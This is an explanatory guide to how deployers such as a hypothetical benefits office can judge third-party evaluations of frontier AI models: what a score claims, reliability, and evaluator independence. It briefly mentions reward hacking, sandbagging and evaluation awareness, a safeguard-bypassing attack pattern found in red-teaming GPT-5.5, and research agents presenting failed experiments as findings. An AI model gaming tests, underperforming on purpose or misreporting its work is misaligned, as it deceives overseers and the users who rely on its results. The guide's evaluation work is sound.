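# How downstream users can check third-party evaluations of frontier AI models

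## What third-party evaluations are and who relies on them

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model or system by an organization other than its developer or user. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers also test their own frontier models and publish results in documents called system cards. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and different ideas about where a model might fail, and in principle they have a smaller stake in a good score.

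Downstream users are the people and organisations that rely on a model someone else made. Few of them test it thoroughly. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that users commonly decide whether to adopt a model based on reported results, partly because reading a result takes no computing power.

A hypothetical city benefits office wants a model to read claim files and draft decision letters. It has a third-party report on the model, in which the evaluator set 250 document tasks, allowed one attempt at each and counted 220 correct, or 88%. A letter that gives the wrong reason for a denial or the wrong appeal deadline can leave someone unable to pay their rent. The office therefore needs to know what it can infer from that score about the model's accuracy on its own letters, and it lacks the staff to repeat the evaluation.

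### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators should start by writing down what they want to measure. This is the first step in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. They then choose tasks, often from a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare models. The choice of tasks determines the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. For example, "document tasks" could mean copying dates and amounts out of a form, or deciding whether a payslip satisfies an eligibility rule, which is harder and much closer to what a benefits office does all day. Public tasks also risk contamination, which means the model may have seen the tasks or answers in training, or may be able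 to find them during the test.

The evaluator next decides whether to test a model or an AI system. An AI system is a product that combines a trained model with document search, filters, tools and instructions, and the same model can be part of many systems. Failures can look different in the two. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) contrasts a general-purpose model that fabricates a historical fact with a customer-service chatbot that fabricates a refund policy. A system in a benefits office might invent an appeal deadline.

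The word for everything that fixes the thing under test, beyond the model's name, is configuration. It covers the version and settings, the company that serves the model, and these parts:

- the harness, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries;
- the budget, meaning the tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), turns, attempts, time or money the model may spend on a task;
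- the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitors and blocks that limit what the model or product will do.

Reports often leave some of this out.

Before the scored run, evaluators adjust prompts, settings and harness to draw out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. With too little of it, the test understates the model's ability. Evaluators can also inflate the score by tuning prompts on the tasks they later score. The Network's guide therefore recommends dividing the tasks beforehand: two to five for exploration, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but keeping the sets separate is important. If the evaluator in the benefits-office case tuned its prompts on all 250 scored tasks, the 88% probably overstates the model's ability.

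The evaluator then runs the test on a few tasks to catch bugs before running the full set. Several attempts per task are better than one, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The evaluation software should keep a log, the full record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and scores. Without it, nobody can tell how the model got its score. The model may have engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task, such as by finding the answers online or disabling a check it was failing. Logs may also contain signs of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. Such a model may behave differently than it would in normal use. One example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

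Scoring is easy when a task has one right answer. A decision letter has no single right wording, so somebody must write a rubric (a grading guide with explicit criteria), and people or a second language model must apply it. Under the Network's guide, evaluators who use a model as judge should compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. A score of "220 correct" out of 250 may therefore come from checking answers against an answer key or from another model's opinions.

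An evaluation ends with a report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets a minimum for what the report should include: the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform, the method, the model or system and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

Many evaluations do not follow this pattern of scored questions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote before taking that name in February 2025, describes three other kinds. In agent evaluations, a model uses tools to work through a task with many steps. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand, often for ways around its safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.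 The institute expected a round of automated tests, with quality checks and reporting, to take one to two weeks, and the most thorough kind to take several weeks. The phrase "independently evaluated" on a vendor's page could refer to any of these kinds of evaluation.

### Who evaluates, and what they publish

The field is small. The head of one non-profit, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

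Government institutes such as those in Britain, Canada and Singapore publish guidance and some test results, and the British institute also publishes Inspect, its open-source testing software. Much of the institutes' work concerns weapons, hacking and other security matters, about which they withhold a lot of information. Among the non-profits, METR studies how well models work autonomously and SecureBio tests their knowledge of biology. Some evaluators post full reports on their own websites, and several have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they answer set questions about test conditions and their own conflicts of interest.

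Benchmark organisations maintain a task set, run many models through it and publish the scores. One example is MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025). Commercial testers work for a client and tend to look at finished applications, so their work is closest to the benefits office's problem. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore-led pilot that paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed such applications.

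Academic papers often cover matters that developers neglect. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model with 248 sources published afterwards, 211 of them wholly from third parties. They found that third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Such papers may be the more useful ones for a benefits office, whose claimants differ in language, age and disability. But only the developer can report with authority on some matters, such as where the training data came from.

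Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some material. ISED lists dangerous content, such as questions about building weapons; attack methods that would help people break a model's safeguards; and test tasks that would lose their value if a developer trained on them. It proposes separate tiers of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. A city office normally gets the public tier. It can still reasonably expect a description of how the evaluator built and checked the hidden tasks, perhaps with a few made-up samples, because ISED calls for this even when the tasks must stay secret.

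Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and called public reporting sparse and inconsistent. Developers sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers didn't know whom to ask. Most evaluators had no more access to the model than an ordinary customer.

### Who relies on the results

A buyer uses evaluations to choose between products. A deployer puts a system into use and is responsible for what it does. An application builder writes a harness around someone else's model, so the resulting configuration differs from the one the evaluator tested. The benefits office is a buyer and a deployer, and it is also a builder if its IT department writes the software that feeds claim files to the model.

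Policy officials rely on evaluations to oversee developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to an Illinois statute, SB 315. The statute requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Such an audit checks whether a company met its obligations, so an official can't use it to learn how well a model reads documents.

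These users normally can't inspect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. They also can't see the evaluator's private tasks, so the benefits office can't compare the 250 tasks with its own claim files. Without the logs, it can't check whether the 30 failures were a nuisance, such as refusals to answer, or serious enough to justify not using the model, such as confident misreadings of a claimant's income.

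How much a user can do about this depends on its staff, and three levels of preparation cover most cases.

A procurement officer, manager or policy official can check what a report contains, notice what is missing, and send written questions to the evaluator or vendor. This requires careful reading, including the footnotes, but no programming.

Someone who can write **prompts and a simple script** can send a few dozen of the office's own cases to the model, save the answers and count the errors. That is enough for a local test, which is a small test that users run on their own cases and configuration before operational use. Many people already test models less formally. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studies "vibe-testing", in which users try their own prompts and judge the answers by personal criteria. In its experiments, personalising both the prompts and the criteria could change which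 model came out ahead. Users therefore have good reason to test on their own cases and to write down their criteria before looking at any answers.

**Agent tests.** A few users have engineers who can let a model use tools over many steps and read the resulting logs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises such teams to reproduce the real tools, memory and filters, and to isolate the test from live systems. For the benefits office, that means using a dummy case database, because a test agent with access to the real one might alter someone's claim.

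### How users read evaluation results

The evidence on this comes mainly from interviews. The closest match to the benefits office is the City of Amsterdam. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people there, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers, about how they choose language models. Interviewees struggled to connect a benchmark score with what it would mean for their own use. Even technical staff did not know well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers give the example of an 88% score on MMLU, which they say is of little help to a policymaker deciding whether a model can draft letters to citizens. Some interviewees also expected that, if shown raw scores, they would be inclined to pick the highest and pass over models that might do the job equally well and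 suit the city better in other ways.

An earlier study, *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), found more caution in interviews with 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. The interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, but were more likely to rule a model out for a poor score than to accept one for a good score. In academic research, a better score could be enough on its own. Product and policy staff wanted more evidence before making decisions that would affect people, and many were building their own tests. One engineer likened a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not very useful for comparing two people.

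People who distrust scores may still use them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) spoke with eight computer science researchers, who doubted the public rankings of models but used them as a rough guide. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about such rankings beforehand. Seven chose models chiefly on the advice of colleagues, so it would not be unusual for a benefits office to ask the neighbouring city what it uses.

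The three studies used small samples, partly recruited through personal contacts, and the American interviews date from September 2024. They also rely on people's reports of their own habits. None gave readers a report and counted the wrong conclusions they drew, so the evidence that people find scores hard to interpret is better than the evidence on which mistakes they make, or how often. Benchmark makers take the danger of misreading seriously. The risk register for *AILuminate* includes users misunderstanding how scores are displayed, and scores appearing without any sign of their uncertainty.

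There is less guidance on interpreting evaluation results than on producing them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes interpretation from the scope of its guide. The American counterpart, NIST AI 800-2, is written for technical staff, which The Box Commons, a small organisation, complained about in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). But insurers and other lay readers increasingly act on the results.

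A lay reader of an evaluation report has two things to check. The first is whether the report is sound: whether the tasks measure what the evaluator claims, whether the evaluator ran and scored them properly, and whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. The second is whether the result holds for the reader's own use. This is a matter of external validity, which means whether a result holds under conditions other than those of the test. Evaluators can do a lot about soundness but much less about external validity, because they rarely know who will use the model or for what. In its early paper, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. In late September 2026, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is still hard to learn much from a test beyond its specific settings.

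An evaluation can pass either of the two checks and fail the other. An evaluator might test the model flawlessly on 250 typed invoices, and the benefits office would learn very little about how it handles handwritten claim forms. The office might learn more from a sloppier test on real claim files, with a few wrong entries in the answer key, provided somebody found them.

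## Identifying the claim a report supports and its bearing on the intended use

Readers need to know what the evaluator is claiming before they can judge whether a report is sound or whether its result holds for their own work. The simplest way to find out is to write the claim in one sentence that names the model, the tasks, the number of attempts and what counted as success. The past tense helps because the test happened once. For the benefits office, the sentence might be: "In one attempt at each of the evaluator's 250 document tasks, the model gave 220 answers that the scoring method accepted."

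A vendor would probably shorten this to "88% accurate on documents". The shorter version extends the result from 250 tasks to documents in general, and from answers that a scoring method accepted to answers that are right. Either step might be fair, but the score alone doesn't justify them.

Writing the sentence requires careful reading but no programming. If the sentence has a gap because the report never explains what counted as correct, the office should ask the evaluator before going further.

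### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts evaluators' claims into claims about capability, comparison and safeguards. Each type needs a different test setup and is easy to misread in a different way.

A capability claim is a claim that a model can do something under strong elicitation. The evaluator should give the model the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would plausibly have, and describe them in the report. Such claims matter most for dangerous abilities, where even a few successes may be cause for concern. If the score was still rising as the budget grew, OpenAI advises readers to treat it as a lower bound on what the model can do. The benefits office is less likely to underestimate the model than to wrongly expect its own plain installation to match what specialists achieved with it.

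For a controlled comparison, the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for every model, and uses either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. OpenAI gives METR's "time horizon" estimates as an example. They express a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish at a given success rate. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models under the new setup so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. A comparison shows which model did better under those conditions, but the better model may still not be good enough for the intended use, since a model that beats its rival by 88% to 80% could still write far too many incorrect letters.

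A safeguards claim is that a product's protections withstand a certain kind of attacker. The evaluator has to define the attacker, then attack as hard as that person would. When the British AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that kept reapplying the pattern from one turn to the next. Testers who had tried only simple prompts could have claimed, at most, that the safeguards resist simple prompts. Evidence that the safeguards held also doesn't show that the model is safe in other respects, though buyers are apt to read it that way. For example, a model that refuses every request for malware can still get an appeal deadline wrong.

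OpenAI has a stake in how evaluators work because they test its models. It suggests its Codex software as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, and warns that safeguard tests with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. Both points may be right, but they also suit OpenAI. Its way of sorting claims is still useful, because readers can apply it to any report without trusting the company.

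In a footnote, OpenAI sets aside claims about misalignment and propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A capability test can't support a claim of this kind, such as "This model rarely deceives its users." OpenAI also leaves out claims about how well a system usually performs in everyday use, which is what the benefits office most wants to know. The 88% looks most like a capability score, but the office can't tell how hard the evaluator worked to raise it.

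### Whether the tasks stand for the ability

Social scientists call a quality like *document understanding* a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that, unlike a person's height, a construct cannot be measured directly. Construct validity therefore depends on how well the chosen tasks represent the construct.

Benchmarks are often poor measures of what they are meant to test, or nobody has shown that they are good ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. The review started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024, filtered them by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining articles. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions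 were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their tasks from conveniently available datasets. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Most papers in the review had a single main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on a sample of 46 that the team reviewed twice. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which buyers may well encounter. Still, its findings are a good reason not to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

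The name given to what a test measures can mislead, as Bean and colleagues show with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose makers called it useful for probing "informal reasoning". To solve a problem, a model must read it correctly, reason through it and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more care when people use it to support claims about logical reasoning. A reader can check any report in the same way by describing its tasks in plain words and judging how much of the claim they support. If the 250 document tasks turn out to consist of finding the date on a form, the evaluator tested only that skill.

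Other tests can help show what a score measures. If a model does well on one test of document reading and badly on another, at least one of them is measuring something else. If its document-reading score rises and falls with all its other scores, the test may be measuring general ability. These are checks of convergent and discriminant validity, respectively, and a lay reader can at least ask the evaluator whether anyone has done them.

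The way an evaluator picks tasks can weaken external validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose convenient numbers, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward ones. The 250 tasks might have a similar bias if the evaluator picked clean, complete documents with one clear answer each, because claim files have missing pages and payslips that contradict the form.

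An experienced caseworker is best placed to spot such differences. Given the task descriptions and a few samples, a caseworker can list what the office's files contain that the test lacked. It would also help to know how people score on the same tasks, since a score of 88% is encouraging if trained staff get 85% but not if they get 99%. Only about a third of the benchmarks in the review included a human baseline.

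### Why an average doesn't establish reliability

Even if the tasks are good stand-ins and the documents look right, the 88% is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model fails the same tasks every time. If it always fails the same 30, they may have something in common, such as handwriting, and the office can keep those files for its staff. But the office can't know which files to hold back if the model fails a different 30 each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to American government guidance on benchmark testing, makes this argument and asks that nobody present a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

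The evidence comes from a paper by the same group, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks: 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the models how confident they were in their work. From the results they calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

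The four consistency measures cover whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. For outcomes, the researchers calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. On a given task, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

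Accuracy is a poor guide to outcome consistency. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 34.7% accuracy and another with 71.5%, and both have an outcome consistency of 0.70. The least accurate agent in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, at 16.7% over the two benchmarks, reaches 0.80, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy score. Readers should also take it from the final version of the study, since a preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results.

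Robustness is the share of normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. Most agents handled broken tools and altered formats well. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning reduced accuracy more, with robustness ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 across the agents in the tracker. This matters for a benefits office because its caseworkers are likely to phrase the same request in different ways.

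Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence is useful. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But their confidence is not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired each success with each failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. In Princeton University's tracker, this held for 75% of pairs with the best agent and 54% with the worst; guessing would give 50%. On these figures, many wrong letters would go out if the office had staff check only those the agent was unsure about.

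To assess safety, a language model read the records and judged how often an agent broke a rule, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do. The newest models broke fewer rules. On the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so this result should be relevant to an office that pays out money.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of that average so that good scores on the other measures couldn't hide a rare disaster. They concede that a model with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, but no model they tested came close. Their study covers only two benchmarks, neither of which involves benefits, and uses one harness for each.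 It shows that accuracy can improve without a matching improvement in reliability, but the office can't apply its figures to its own use.

The reliability the office needs depends on who checks the letters. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. Their 90% figure is illustrative and doesn't come from data, but the example fits the benefits office. A model at 88% might reasonably draft letters for a caseworker who compares each one with the file. If the caseworker only skims the letters for tone, the model is in effect working alone.

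### When success at tasks isn't useful work

A model can also carry out every step of a job and still produce something nobody can use. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would, from 1 to 6.

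The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, and the only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the harness. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1. The agents had dropped their most promising ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the failures as findings. An automated reviewer in the setup never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, had much the same result.

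Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them harsher, though they found a few minor results interesting. Still, a benchmark that only checked whether the code ran and the paper compiled would have scored these agents very highly. Decision letters don't call for originality, so the office needn't expect failure on that scale. But its letters could also pass simple checks and still be wrong, since a letter can have the right name, amount and layout and give a reason for denial that the file doesn't support.

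### What the 88% covers in the benefits office

To match the claim to the intended use, the office should list what a good decision letter requires and compare each requirement with the sentence that states the claim.

| What the office needs | Does the 88% address it? | What the office should find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the file correctly | Partly, if the tasks involved reading similar documents | What the documents were, and what the model had to find in them |
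| It applies the correct rule | Only if the tasks asked for eligibility decisions, and then only under the rules in the test | Whether any task required a rule, and whose rule it was |
| It invents no facts | Probably not; a scorer looking for one right answer may ignore a false statement next to it | Whether the evaluator counted unsupported statements |
| It gives the same decision on the same file each time | No; the evaluator allowed one attempt per task | Whether anyone has run the tasks repeatedly |

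So the score covers only part of one of the four needs. A caseworker and a manager can fill in a table like this without technical help. If nobody has checked consistency, the office will need someone who can write a simple script to run the same files several times.

The office should also check what counted as one "task". If each task asked for a single fact and a letter depends on five, 88% accuracy per task would mean that only about 53% of letters have all five facts correct, assuming errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster in difficult files, so the true figure would probably be higher, but the office shouldn't assume it is close to 88%.

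### Grounds for setting a report aside

Some reports aren't worth checking further. If the office still can't complete the claim sentence after writing to the evaluator, it doesn't know what the score measures, and later checks won't fix that. A report can also be clear but irrelevant to the office's intended use. A test of whether a model helps people build weapons may be excellent work, but it has no bearing on any row of the table, and neither does a comparison that covers only models the office can't buy.

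If an evaluator overstates its conclusion, for example by declaring a model "ready for public administration" after testing it on 250 form-reading tasks, the office can ignore the conclusion and still use the result, provided the tasks are relevant. It also should not discard a report for covering only part of its needs, since hardly any report will cover them all.

If the office sets a report aside, it has to look elsewhere for evidence, but this doesn't count against the model. Here, the office should ask the evaluator for a description of the 250 tasks and a few samples. If the tasks involved reading documents like those in a claim file, the report is worth checking further, but only as evidence about reading. If they were multiple-choice questions about office procedure, the office can set the report aside.

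## Checking the evaluator's independence and access

If the 250 tasks involve reading documents like the office's own, the office should next find out who produced the 88% score and under what conditions. An evaluator may have a reason to want a high score, or may have had too little access to the model to support its conclusions. A procurement officer or manager can check most of this by reading the report's disclosures and writing to the evaluator.

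| Question for the evaluator | What the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Who paid, and did the payment depend on the result? | If it did, the office should ignore any favourable finding. A fixed fee from the developer is a smaller worry, but still a reason to want a second source. |
| Who chose the tests? | If the developer did, the tests may cover only what its model does well. |
| Who could edit the report or block its publication? | If the developer could, a lack of bad news means little, and there may be other reports that nobody published. |
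| What could the evaluator see? | With a customer's access, an evaluator can report what the model answered. It can say much less about what the model would do without its safeguards. |
| How long did the evaluator have? | If it found a fault in two days, the fault is real. If it found none in two days, there may still be plenty. |
| Does the evaluator need the developer's goodwill to test the next model? | If so, the wording may be softer than the results, and the office should go by the numbers. |

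An evaluator with ties to the developer will normally lean towards a favourable report, so its unfavourable findings deserve more trust than its favourable ones. The reverse is true of an evaluator with ties to a rival. Neither kind of tie proves a score wrong, but either is a reason to want more evidence from other sources.

*Audit Cards* (2025) has a fuller checklist, based on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation. The checklist covers the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the method, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process and any review of the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The office can use these headings to note what a report leaves out. Public reporting is patchy across the field, so an omission is a reason to ask the evaluator for the missing information before discarding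 the report.

### Who pays and who chooses the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders, and found that developers had run 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small set of charities, companies and governments supplied much of the funding, so a buyer who wants a second opinion should check whether the second evaluator has the same funder as the first. The study could count only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be others.

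Taking a developer's money needn't disqualify an evaluator. SecureBio, the biology non-profit, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses this in each public report and refuses any funding that depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, developers have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator that takes no fee may therefore still risk losing free use of expensive models.

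Wanting future access to a developer's models can make an evaluator less independent. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan repeats what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is second-hand and she names no evaluators, but the incentive is clear enough. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

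Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed a similar fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would help start. Pooling would make an evaluator's income depend less on pleasing any single developer, but each developer would still control evaluators' access.

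The Frontier Model Forum sees three uses for outside assessments: to confirm a developer's claims, to add an independent method and to supply extra expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which in practice gives the developer a lot of discretion. Readers should find out which of the three uses a report served. An evaluator that reruns a developer's own test to confirm the score will also repeat any flaw in the choice of tasks. If the vendor picked the 250 document tasks and the evaluator only ran them, the evaluator has confirmed the count but not that the tasks were a fair sample.

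Whoever chooses the tests also decides which people they cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed third-party assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The benefits office can check whether the listed tests cover people like its own claimants, such as those who fill in forms by hand or in a second language.

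### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, has written a standard for independence, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (December 2025). The non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to the *Governance* page on Transluce's website.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, groups its own commitments under the standard into five areas: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and care with sensitive information. For example, SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a draft so they can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in the public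 report.

The checklist that evaluators complete under AEF-1 covers many of the questions in the table above, but the answers are self-reported.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, asks for more. It concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like that of its own staff. Under the letter's terms:

- a developer may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings;
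- each developer should embed several evaluators, and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company;
- evaluators should see what senior employees see when they do similar risk assessments, and should be able to speak directly to the board;
- developers may redact a report only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and customers' privacy;
- evaluators need protection from lawsuits and from loss of funding after an unflattering report.

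The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several professors with no evaluation business. They also include the heads of several evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work if developers agree.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes that the Forum's members are independent. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. He applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks most people would trust it less if the companies were BP and Shell. He expects the reply that some donors have given their stakes to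 charity and some former employees have sold their shares, but answers that the structure is the problem, whatever individuals intend.

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then went through it clause by clause in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

The checklist question in section 2.4(5) is whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who left recently, past consultants and people with a pending job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites METR's autumn 2026 review of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was accurate, and METR apparently disclosed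 the talks in its report, since Bak-Coleman's link leads to the disclosures there. But someone who read only the checklist answer would not have known about the talks.

Section 2.2 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator but doesn't mention control by a competitor. Section 2.4(3) only requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an evaluator with investment from a competitor. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

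Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure an evaluator. He imagines an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company under test and whose father funds both organisations, and says no specific prompt in the checklist would bring this to light. The general duty to disclose looks broad enough to cover the sister's shares, but an evaluator who works through the prompts one by one might overlook them.

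His cases about jobs and investments show that ties existed, but not that any tie changed a finding. They are still a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of independence. The benefits office can cover most of the gaps with one broad question: in the past four years, has anyone who worked on this report, or a close relative, worked for, taken money from, held shares in or discussed a job with the developer or one of its rivals? It should separately ask who funds the evaluator and whether those funders own stakes in AI companies.

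### What a developer can remove

METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from using AI, and it saw much more of the evidence than its readers did. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where it had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

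Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR concedes that the report is not transparent about its evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

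Both sides' accounts are consistent. METR was free to criticise Anthropic, and wrote that the company's own public risk report understated the acceleration. But readers mostly got METR's conclusion rather than the evidence it had access to. They have to weigh the report by METR's record and interests, much as a court weighs an expert witness's opinion. The evaluator's job talks therefore matter more than they would if anyone could check the data.

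A developer has less reason to redact a report on a test of ordinary paperwork. If the report on the 250 tasks contains redactions, the office should ask who wanted them and whether they affect the conclusion. SecureBio promises to state in its own reports whether redactions affect the conclusion.

### What the evaluator could see

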